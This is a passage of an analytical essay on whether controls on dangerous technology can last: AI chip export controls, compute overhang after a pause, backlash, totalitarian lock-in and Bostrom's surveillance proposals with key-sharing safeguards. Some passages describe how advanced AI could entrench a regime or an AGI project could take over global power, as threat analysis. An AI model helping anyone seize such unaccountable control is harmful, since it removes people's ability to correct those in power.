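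Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said that the restrictions have not slowed Chinese AI (Broadband Breakfast, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans*), but Nvidia wants to sell in China. Chatham House has no such interest, and its *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) also predicts that the controls will largely fail if the United States relies on them alone. However, only about 10 per cent of the AI computing power installed since 2022 is in China, compared with 72 per cent in the United States. The controls have probably limited China's computing power considerably but its models less, because developers have learnt to do more with each chip.

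### Political backlash

Those harmed by a control can try to get it repealed instead of breaking it. Nvidia lobbied for permission to sell more capable chips to China, and the administration later granted part of its request. In March 2026 two senators asked whether denials of smuggling by Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, had influenced those licences, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026). By December, the backlash in Congress was directed at Nvidia and favoured stricter controls.

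Prohibition is the standard historical example of evasion and backlash combining. The United States banned the sale of alcohol in 1920. In 1991 the economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated Americans' drinking from deaths, arrests and other indirect measures. Consumption fell at first to about 30 per cent of its earlier level, then rose within several years to 60 or 70 per cent as illegal suppliers became established. The ban was still reducing drinking when voters turned against it, and states ratified its repeal in 1933.

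A control can lose political support before it stops working. Under Prohibition, voters had seen gangsters, corrupt police and a loss of tax revenue, and many of them had never thought moderate drinking was wrong. A ban on dangerous AI would start with one advantage, since few people want to build such a system themselves. But if it also took away cheap services that millions of people used every day, they would notice the loss at once and would not see the catastrophe it prevented.

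### Does a pause store up computing power?

A pause in AI development might produce a more dangerous reaction when it ends. If governments stopped developers from training stronger models but factories kept making chips, unused computing power would build up, which AI researchers call a compute overhang. The first model trained after the pause could then be a much larger advance than usual, and people would have less time to notice problems.

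A two-year pause could end with an almost 50-fold jump in effective computing power. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock grew at the same rate, it would be about six times as large after two years. If researchers also kept improving their methods at the 2.8-fold yearly rate that Epoch AI estimated in 2024, the same chips would do nearly eight times as much.

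The main reply is that a pause does not create this computing power. Without the pause, developers would have used the same chips to reach the same level sooner. After a two-year pause, AI would therefore be no more advanced than it would otherwise have been, and the world would have had two more years to prepare. But the world would lose experience with the models in between. That loss is serious if people mostly learn how to make AI safe by studying increasingly strong systems, but less so if they can make good use of the time with the models they already have.

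The stock of chips might also grow more slowly during a pause. Companies buy many of their chips to train new models, and investors might not pay for data centres that nobody could use for training. But developers also need chips to answer customers' questions, so production would not stop.

Engineers also cannot always use a much larger machine immediately. But OpenAI's recent jump in pretraining, as gw interprets it, suggests that stored-up progress can still take effect within months, though not overnight.

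Older technologies give less reason to worry. In 2023 Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, looked for technologies that had jumped back to their earlier trend after a pause and found no clear example. The Empire State Building, at 381 metres, was the world's tallest building for about 40 years after 1931, and the World Trade Center then beat it by only 36 metres. But few earlier technologies depended this heavily on general-purpose equipment, which other customers would keep buying during a pause.

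Governments could reduce the jump by raising the limit in steps, as in Koh's proposal to cap how fast a technology grows. They could also limit chips as well as training, as the MIRI draft treaty would. Both remedies work only if the pause ends in an orderly way. If one state breaks the pause, it could use its whole stockpile at once while the others were still complying, so the temptation to cheat grows with every year that chips accumulate.

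### Does repression create the people it is meant to stop?

Preventive policing depends on few people wanting to destroy civilisation. Ćirković argues that harsh control would produce more of them. He objects that Bostrom treats this group, the "apocalyptic residual", as almost fixed, when its size depends on what people have lived through. He proposes that totalitarianism, in which he includes both repressive governments and the ideologies behind them, radicalises a significant fraction of its members.

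Ćirković calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye, an astrophysicist, watches Red Guards beat her father to death during the Cultural Revolution. Years later, while working at a secret military base, she receives a message from another planet urging humans to stay silent. She has come to despise humanity, so she answers and invites an invasion.

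He warns of a vicious circle in which governments expand surveillance to stop a few potential attackers, the surveillance slides into totalitarianism, and totalitarianism radicalises more people. We can calculate how strong this effect would have to be. If N people attempt an attack and the police stop a fraction p of them, the expected number of successful attacks is N × (1 − p).

| Share of attacks stopped before stricter control | Share stopped after | Increase in attackers that would cancel the gain |
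|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 1.25-fold |
| 90% | 95% | Twofold |
| 90% | 99% | Tenfold |
| 99% | 99.9% | Tenfold |

An oppressive system that is not very effective is the most likely to defeat itself. If it raises the share of attackers stopped from 50 to 60 per cent, a 25 per cent increase in attackers would cancel the benefit. A highly effective system could survive a great deal of radicalisation, although it might be intolerable for other reasons.

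Ćirković offers no data on the size of the effect. His main illustration is a novel, and even there, Ye's chief ally is an American billionaire who turned against humanity because of his ecological beliefs. Aum Shinrikyo, the closest real case to the apocalyptic residual, also fits his argument poorly. The sect, which released sarin on the Tokyo underground in 1995, expected the end of the world and recruited educated young people in a free and prosperous democracy.

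The evidence from research on terrorism is mixed. In 2009 Gary LaFree, Laura Dugan and Raven Korte examined six British measures against political violence in Northern Ireland, including internment, the imprisonment of suspects without trial. They found more support for backlash than for deterrence. Only one measure, a large military operation in 1972, was followed by a significant fall in the risk of new attacks. In a 2017 study of 149 countries, James Piazza found that domestic terrorism was more common where governments closed off peaceful ways to dissent.

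But Jason Lyall found the opposite in a 2009 study of Chechnya. He compared villages that Russian artillery had shelled more or less at random with similar villages that had not been shelled. Insurgent attacks fell by about a quarter more in the shelled villages. Alberto Abadie found in 2006 that countries with an intermediate level of political freedom had more terrorism than either free countries or strict autocracies. Very repressive governments may prevent attacks or just hide them.

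Ćirković's claim is therefore plausible for some forms of repression, especially those that leave people no peaceful way to object. But none of these studies measures the number of people who want to destroy civilisation, which his claim depends on. Such people are so rare that ordinary surveys would miss them, and most terrorists have political aims that require the world to survive. His practical advice, to study how such people become radicalised and to avoid unnecessary repression, is sensible even if repression turns out to have only a small effect on their number.

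### When resistance fades

People sometimes stop resisting a control, especially when complying costs them little. From 1975, most new American cars had catalytic converters, which leaded petrol damages. Leaded petrol was a few cents a gallon cheaper, and surveys in the early 1980s found that more than a tenth of drivers who needed unleaded were using leaded. In 1985 regulators ordered refiners to remove most of the remaining lead. Drivers could then save little by buying leaded petrol, so they had less and less reason to cheat.

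A substitute can also give companies a reason to support a ban, as it did for makers of alternatives to CFCs under the Montreal Protocol. Huawei similarly benefits when Nvidia's chips are hard to get, and China's refusal of the H200 reduced legal demand for that chip more than American officials were then trying to. But if a control is meant to keep someone from getting a capability, a good substitute ends the resistance by defeating the control. Unlike unleaded petrol, a rival's AI chip doesn't help, because a substitute helps only if it lacks the danger of the product it replaces.

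Support for a rule can grow after it takes effect. Ireland banned smoking in pubs in March 2004. Geoffrey Fong and colleagues surveyed Irish smokers before and after the ban, and found that support for a total ban in pubs had risen from 13 to 46 per cent. Smokers had found the ban tolerable and could see others complying. People cannot see for themselves whether a distant laboratory is complying with a limit on AI, so inspectors would have to provide that reassurance.

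Public disapproval can restrain a technology even without a law. Google launched Google Glass, $1,500 glasses with a small display, in 2013 and withdrew the consumer version within two years. Thierer thinks the price may have been partly to blame, but finds people's discomfort with the device an equally convincing explanation. Disapproval works best on products that people use in front of others, and would have little effect on a developer who could earn billions from a secret model.

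How long a control has to last may matter more than how much resistance it provokes. Smugglers needed a year or two to build a large trade in AI chips, and Huawei will still be far behind Nvidia several years after the controls began. A two-year limit to allow time for safety research could therefore succeed despite smuggling and Huawei's progress. But a limit lasting decades would give smugglers time to organise, rivals time to build their own factories and voters time to forget why they agreed to it.

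## Could worldwide control last, and at what cost?

Some dangers might need control for much longer than a few decades. Bostrom says a vulnerability opens when somebody discovers an easy way to cause mass destruction, and closes when people can afford a defence against it. If no defence is possible and the discovery isn't forgotten, the danger is permanent, so the control has to be permanent too.

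If a worldwide controller has to last a long time, people who can vote it out or overthrow it may do so shortly before they need it. But if they can't remove it, nobody can correct it when it makes a mistake or when the wrong people take charge. Writers on long-term risks call this lock-in, a state of affairs that the people living under it can no longer reverse.

### Why totalitarian regimes have ended

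No government has ever ruled the world, so the nearest evidence comes from totalitarian states, which tried to control almost every part of their citizens' lives. In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) asked whether such a state could last indefinitely. In an early summary on Econlib (2005), he said the best thing about the main ones was that they did not last very long. Hitler's lasted just over 12 years. The Soviet Communist Party fell after 74 years, and it had greatly reduced its killing after Stalin died. After Mao died, Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people return to relatively normal lives.

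Caplan thinks succession was the main obstacle to totalitarian regimes lasting longer. A regime outlives its founder only if the next leaders still believe in it. It could keep them loyal by shutting them off from the outside world, but it would then fall dangerously behind freer rivals. If it let them see those rivals, some would lose faith. Mikhail Gorbachev, for example, travelled in Western Europe in the 1970s and later recalled wondering why Soviet citizens lived worse than people there.

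North Korea only partly fits this account. The Kim family has ruled since 1948 and has passed power from father to son twice. It kept the country closed, which left it poor, as Caplan would expect. But going to school in Switzerland did not make Kim Jong Un a reformer. A regime's rivals also do not have to be free to defeat it, since Nazi Germany lost the war largely to Stalin's Soviet Union.

A world government would have no rivals, so it could isolate its future leaders without falling behind anyone, and its subjects would have no better-run country to compare it with. Technology might then solve the rest of the succession problem. In the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government*, law professor Ilya Somin explains Caplan's reasoning that rulers might live much longer and might screen possible successors for loyalty and conformity. Caplan therefore sees any movement towards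 world government as the great political danger.

Caplan does not expect revolution to be much of a safeguard either. The economist Ludwig von Mises argued that dictators must follow public opinion or lose power. In *Mises' democracy–dictatorship equivalence theorem*, Caplan (2008) replies that Mises seriously overestimated how much the threat of revolt constrains dictators.

### How AI could keep a regime in place

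Caplan wrote before today's AI systems existed. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, updates his argument. It lists the forces that have ended totalitarian regimes and explains how advanced AI could weaken each of them.

| What ended past regimes | How AI could remove it | What might still end the regime |
|---|---|---|
| Rival states | One state gains a decisive military lead, then watches for anyone catching up | A rival with AI just as good |
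| Resistance at home | AI monitors everyone, and autonomous weapons replace soldiers | Sabotage by the people who run the machines |
| The ruler's death | An AI system goes on pursuing the ruler's aims | A flaw in those aims |

Replacing soldiers with AI may matter as much for keeping control as watching citizens, because an AI police force might not refuse orders as human soldiers sometimes have. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, an elite unit refused to storm the parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

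The least familiar mechanism would keep the regime's aims fixed. Human successors reinterpret the aims they inherit, but a computer can store many copies of an instruction, compare them regularly and restore any that differ from the majority. Suppose each copy has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being corrupted between checks. The chance that most copies are corrupted before the next check is then about three in a million with three copies, and about one in eight trillion with nine.

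This method preserves the wording of an aim even if the aim is a mistake. An AI system could also misunderstand an instruction that it had stored perfectly. In a 2022 report, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI-run institutions could pursue fixed aims for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers supported the institutions at the start and nothing from outside stopped them.

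80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century at below 1 per cent. It assumes that a dictator who had the necessary technology and tried to entrench himself would succeed only about 5 per cent of the time. Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. Spread evenly, that is about 0.5 per cent a century, so the two estimates are close. Both are guesses, with no past case to base them on.

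Lock-in might also happen without anyone choosing to create a world government. *AGI and World Government*, from the research organisation Forethought, considers what would follow if the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all human intellectual work, grew into a world government in practice. It tentatively favours a state-led project, because company boards were not designed or tested to restrain political power. A chief executive whose AI obeyed only him could outwit or ignore the board.

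### Hanson's objections to world government

Robin Hanson, who doubts Bostrom's hypothesis, worries among other things that a world government could destroy itself. In *World Government Risks Collective Suicide*, he imagines a person whose mood changes every month and who dies the first time it turns suicidal. That person needs about 1,000 safe months in a row to reach 83. A world government would need a much longer unbroken run of sane decisions. If it had a one-in-a-thousand chance of making a fatal decision each year, for example, it would have only a 37 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years. When there are many powers and one destroys itself, others can take over its place and resources.

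But competition protects civilisation only if one power's ruin doesn't spread to the others. If nine states could each destroy the world, and each had the same one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so every year, the yearly risk would be about nine times as high as under one government. Civilisation's chance of lasting 1,000 years would be roughly one in 8,000. A reader commenting on Hanson's post similarly suggested minimising the number of actors with that capability. Hanson's argument is therefore stronger for mistakes such as a ruinous economic policy than for the dangers that led Bostrom to consider world government.

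Hanson also thinks competition corrects bad goals. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, he suggests that weak government was a big reason past societies had the competition that kept them adapting to their circumstances. A stronger government could pursue a harmful goal for longer. This worries him partly because of his own invention, futarchy, in which people choose goals and betting markets identify the policies most likely to achieve them. He believes a world government of any existing kind would probably not last long, but in *Beware Competent World Govt* he fears that futarchy could make one competent enough to survive. If its goal were to preserve itself while keeping residents content, it might suppress every rival while people lived comfortably and humanity declined.

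Hanson's longest-range worry is that humanity may never spread to other stars. In *Our Likely Future Filter*, he calls a stable, restrictive world government the biggest obstacle. Such a government might forbid the journey because the settlers' descendants could return and fight for control of the Earth. He expects the trend towards larger and more capable states to continue even if AI comes to dominate society. One reader doubted that any government could last for the half a billion years that Hanson thinks the Earth can still support advanced life.

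Hanson would not redesign the world around Bostrom's scenario in any case. His *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* cites the lawyers' warning that extreme cases make bad law, because it is very hard to weigh a speculative disaster that calls for more government against one that calls for less. He also notes the lack of data showing that small groups are becoming more destructive, and quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than one could 2,000 years earlier. That is roughly true so far. A co-pilot who crashed an airliner in 2015 killed 149 others, but centuries earlier an arsonist in a crowded wooden theatre might have killed as many. This record, like other evidence from past weapons, doesn't rule out a sudden change.

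### The costs of a single authority

Bostrom concedes much to these critics. Better surveillance could help despots survive rebellions, or let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. People who believed everything they said was recorded might become timid and conventional. A world government could grow sluggish and lose touch with the people it governed. It would also be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured it, the new rulers might never allow experiments that could show people a better way to live.

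Somin adds that nobody could leave a world government, though he admits it might make migration between regions easier. People have always escaped bad governments by moving, and he thinks this disciplines rulers better than voting does, because moving makes a real difference to a person's life and a single vote almost never does. He also doubts that a federal constitution would limit a world government for long, since central power has tended to grow in the United States, Canada and Australia, especially during crises.

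Somin also shows how a small yearly risk builds up. If a democratic world government had a 1 per cent chance of becoming a dictatorship each year, the chance over a century would be 63 per cent. Somin gives the figure as 37 per cent, but that is the chance of it remaining a democracy. The 1 per cent is only an illustration, but he makes a fair point that anyone who would take precautions against an unlikely environmental disaster should also take them against an unlikely tyranny.

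*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* argues that Bostrom's remedy would probably increase the risk of catastrophe. A state that must prevent every dangerous act has to stay in power first, so it would have reason to crush dissent and hold back any invention that might strengthen its opponents, including defences against black balls. It would also want the most dangerous technologies for itself. Bostrom himself mentions that a global authority might keep nuclear weapons to deter a breakaway state, and his surveillance system relies on AI that watches everyone. The essay estimates that at least 15 per cent of people would strongly resist such a government, and killing all of them would meet Bostrom's definition of the devastation of civilisation.

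This last point is the weakest, because a government with that much control might not need to kill its opponents. Bostrom notes that an AI police force could keep a ruler in power without mass killing. The point about motives is much stronger. A government with the power to prevent a catastrophe may still lack the will to do so. Many governments, for example, still subsidise fossil fuels despite the damage they do.

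The essay argues instead for letting many people invent quickly, in the hope that they find each antidote before or alongside the danger. But an antidote can take months to reach people after it is found. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the publication of the virus's genome in January 2020, yet nobody outside a trial received it until December. A deadlier virus could have killed billions by then. The essay also accepts that moderate international policing of the most dangerous technologies could reduce risk.

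Bostrom never recommends a world government all things considered. But he does say that, considering the vulnerable world hypothesis alone, it would suffice for one superpower to become dominant enough to impose its own solution in an emergency, and that the means need not all be legitimate. A government that wanted to dominate the world could easily use this reasoning, whatever Bostrom intended.

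The sociologist James Hughes defends stronger international institutions in IEET's *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*. He thinks people notice the harm governments do but overlook the harm of having none. As evidence, he suggests that life without a government in Somalia affected the average person more than the worst of Stalin's rule did. That comparison is doubtful, because in 2007 the economist Peter Leeson found that Somalis were better off on nearly all of 18 measures than they had been under their last government, which was brutal. The two cases suggest that the quality of a government matters at least as much as its existence.

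Another reply is that the world is already locked in. *Are competing nation states already in lock in*, a question posted on an internet forum, sets out the argument without endorsing it. All states would gain from ending their competition for power, but any state that stops competing risks conquest. This is a real drawback of the present order, but people can still change their governments and learn from neighbours, which a totalitarian world state might prevent.

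### A system held in reserve

Bostrom thinks it would be too late to establish worldwide control after somebody finds a black ball, even though permanent control is itself dangerous. States took decades to agree on limited nuclear disarmament, although everyone accepted the danger and the weapons cost them more than $10 trillion. A new agreement takes time to explain, negotiate and put into effect, and one country may change its mind before the last holdout joins. Governments could have only days between seeing a danger and having to stop it. That interval could even be negative if they can't describe the danger without teaching people how to cause it.

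This argument is convincing for a weapon that anyone could make immediately from common materials, but it is weaker for a technology that needs rare equipment, because governments could control that equipment in the meantime.

Bostrom's own compromise is to build a surveillance system early and leave it mostly switched off, which he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". To illustrate the drawback, he quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined compulsory cameras in every home that officials could switch on only with a warrant. Officials might respect the law for many years, but the cameras would be hard to remove and would be available to the first government that wanted to abuse them. Bostrom replies that a system built carefully in a calm period might still be safer than one that frightened governments rushed to build in a crisis.

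The risk depends on how long the system stands ready. The table gives the chance that somebody seizes it at least once.

| Yearly chance of seizure | Over 10 years | Over 50 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% |

One possible safeguard is what Bostrom calls structured transparency. Several independent bodies must agree before the system will run, and each official sees only the information they need. Suppose five bodies each hold a key. Each has a 10 per cent chance of being taken over by people who would abuse the system, and a 95 per cent chance of responding in time to a real emergency.

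| Keys needed | Chance that abusers hold enough keys | Chance of acting in time |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 41% | Almost 100% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 99.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 77% |

On these figures, requiring three keys largely avoids the dilemma. The calculation assumes that the five bodies fail independently, though a popular ideology or a worldwide panic could affect all five. The keys would also have to switch on the whole system at once, because if officials had to vote on each suspect, even the three-key rule would miss about one emergency in 860. That is too many if thousands of people each had the means to kill billions.

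A system kept in reserve might also prove unreliable. Bostrom accepts that design flaws might appear only after a period of normal operation. The system would have to stop almost every attack from its first day, but nobody could test whether it would without running it at full strength, which keeping it in reserve was meant to avoid.

Its designers would also face the original problem of foresight, because they would have to build the controller before anyone knew what it would control. Cameras might catch someone assembling a bomb, but they could miss someone releasing a virus if the activity looked like ordinary laboratory work. To be ready for any threat, the system would need very broad powers, which are the easiest to abuse. The Collingridge dilemma also applies to the controller, which is itself a transformative technology, because police forces, courts and governments would come to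 depend on it. Collingridge's remedy would mean leaving somebody able to switch it off.

Strengthening policing within states without also strengthening global governance might be worse than doing neither. Bostrom warns that stronger policing at home could make wars between states more likely or more destructive, because the bloodiest past wars depended on governments that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their people. Surveillance is advancing faster than global governance, so states are more likely to achieve the policing than the governance.

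### Weaker forms of authority

Many proposals lie between the present order and a world state. For example, an authority could have power over only a few named dangers. Bostrom suggests starting with biology, by tracking important materials, checking the backgrounds of staff in certain laboratories and protecting whistleblowers. Governments could require customers to order DNA from a few closely monitored suppliers, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. An inspectorate for advanced chips could play a similar role for AI.

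International bodies that cover only a fixed list of dangers are strong enough to deal with those that depend on something scarce, and abuse of one body's powers wouldn't necessarily spread to the rest of life. They can't help with a danger that isn't on the list, and Bostrom warns that their protection may be temporary. Drafters could leave the list open, but the authority might then extend it. The UN Security Council may act against any "threat to the peace" and decides for itself what counts as one. In 2014 it decided that the Ebola epidemic did. Most people welcomed that decision, but a less benign body could use similar wording to justify almost anything.

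A narrow authority can also be permanent. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) considers superintelligent surveillance in a future where people settle space. It starts from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which only enforces contracts, protects property and defends against attack. People could live in almost any kind of society as long as they obeyed a few rules. But if nobody could challenge the watchmen, nobody could correct a mistake in those rules.

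Power could instead stay divided among several bodies or states. Somin believes a few major powers can solve most global problems together, because they produce most of the world's greenhouse gases and own most of its banks. Such cooperation would work well in Bostrom's case of severe global warming, since civilisation can survive some cheating. It could also work for an arms race among a few states, if they could check on one another. It would not stop individuals from using a weapon of mass destruction that was easy to make, because one badly policed country would be enough for a disaster.

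Emergency powers could expire unless people renewed them. The Roman Republic appointed dictators for at most six months at a time, and this worked for about three centuries. Then Sulla took the office without a time limit in 82 BC, and Julius Caesar accepted it for life in 44 BC. Both commanded armies that the other institutions could not match. An expiry date is therefore useful only if somebody else is strong enough to enforce it, and nobody could enforce one against a world authority with a monopoly of force.

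Controls with an expiry date suit temporary dangers. If a vaccine would be ready in three years, strict control of a virus could end then, and at a 1 per cent yearly risk of seizure, the total risk would be only about 3 per cent. If no defence ever came, the danger would return whenever the controls expired, and governments would probably keep renewing them. Governments often renew temporary powers anyway. In 2001 the American Congress gave officials wider access to business records until the end of 2005, then extended the power several times before it lapsed in March 2020.

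Bostrom also suggests a way for citizens to oversee the people running the surveillance. Software would send each suspicious recording, with identities hidden, to 100 randomly chosen people, and the authorities would learn who was in it only if at least ten of them thought it deserved investigation. If the software raised one false alarm per person per decade, each adult in the world would have to judge a recording about once a month. This could stop an officer from spying on a former spouse. It would be much less effective against a government that changed the software's definition of "suspicious", because the reviewers would see only the recordings the software sent them.

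Oversight of the American government's power to obtain business records first failed and later succeeded. From 2006 the NSA used this power to collect the phone records of millions of Americans, and the court that supervised the programme approved it in secret. The public learned of it only in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor, gave documents to journalists. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised the programme, and Congress ended it. Snowden had met the journalists in Hong Kong and then found refuge in Russia, but under a single worldwide authority, someone in his position would have no other country to flee to.
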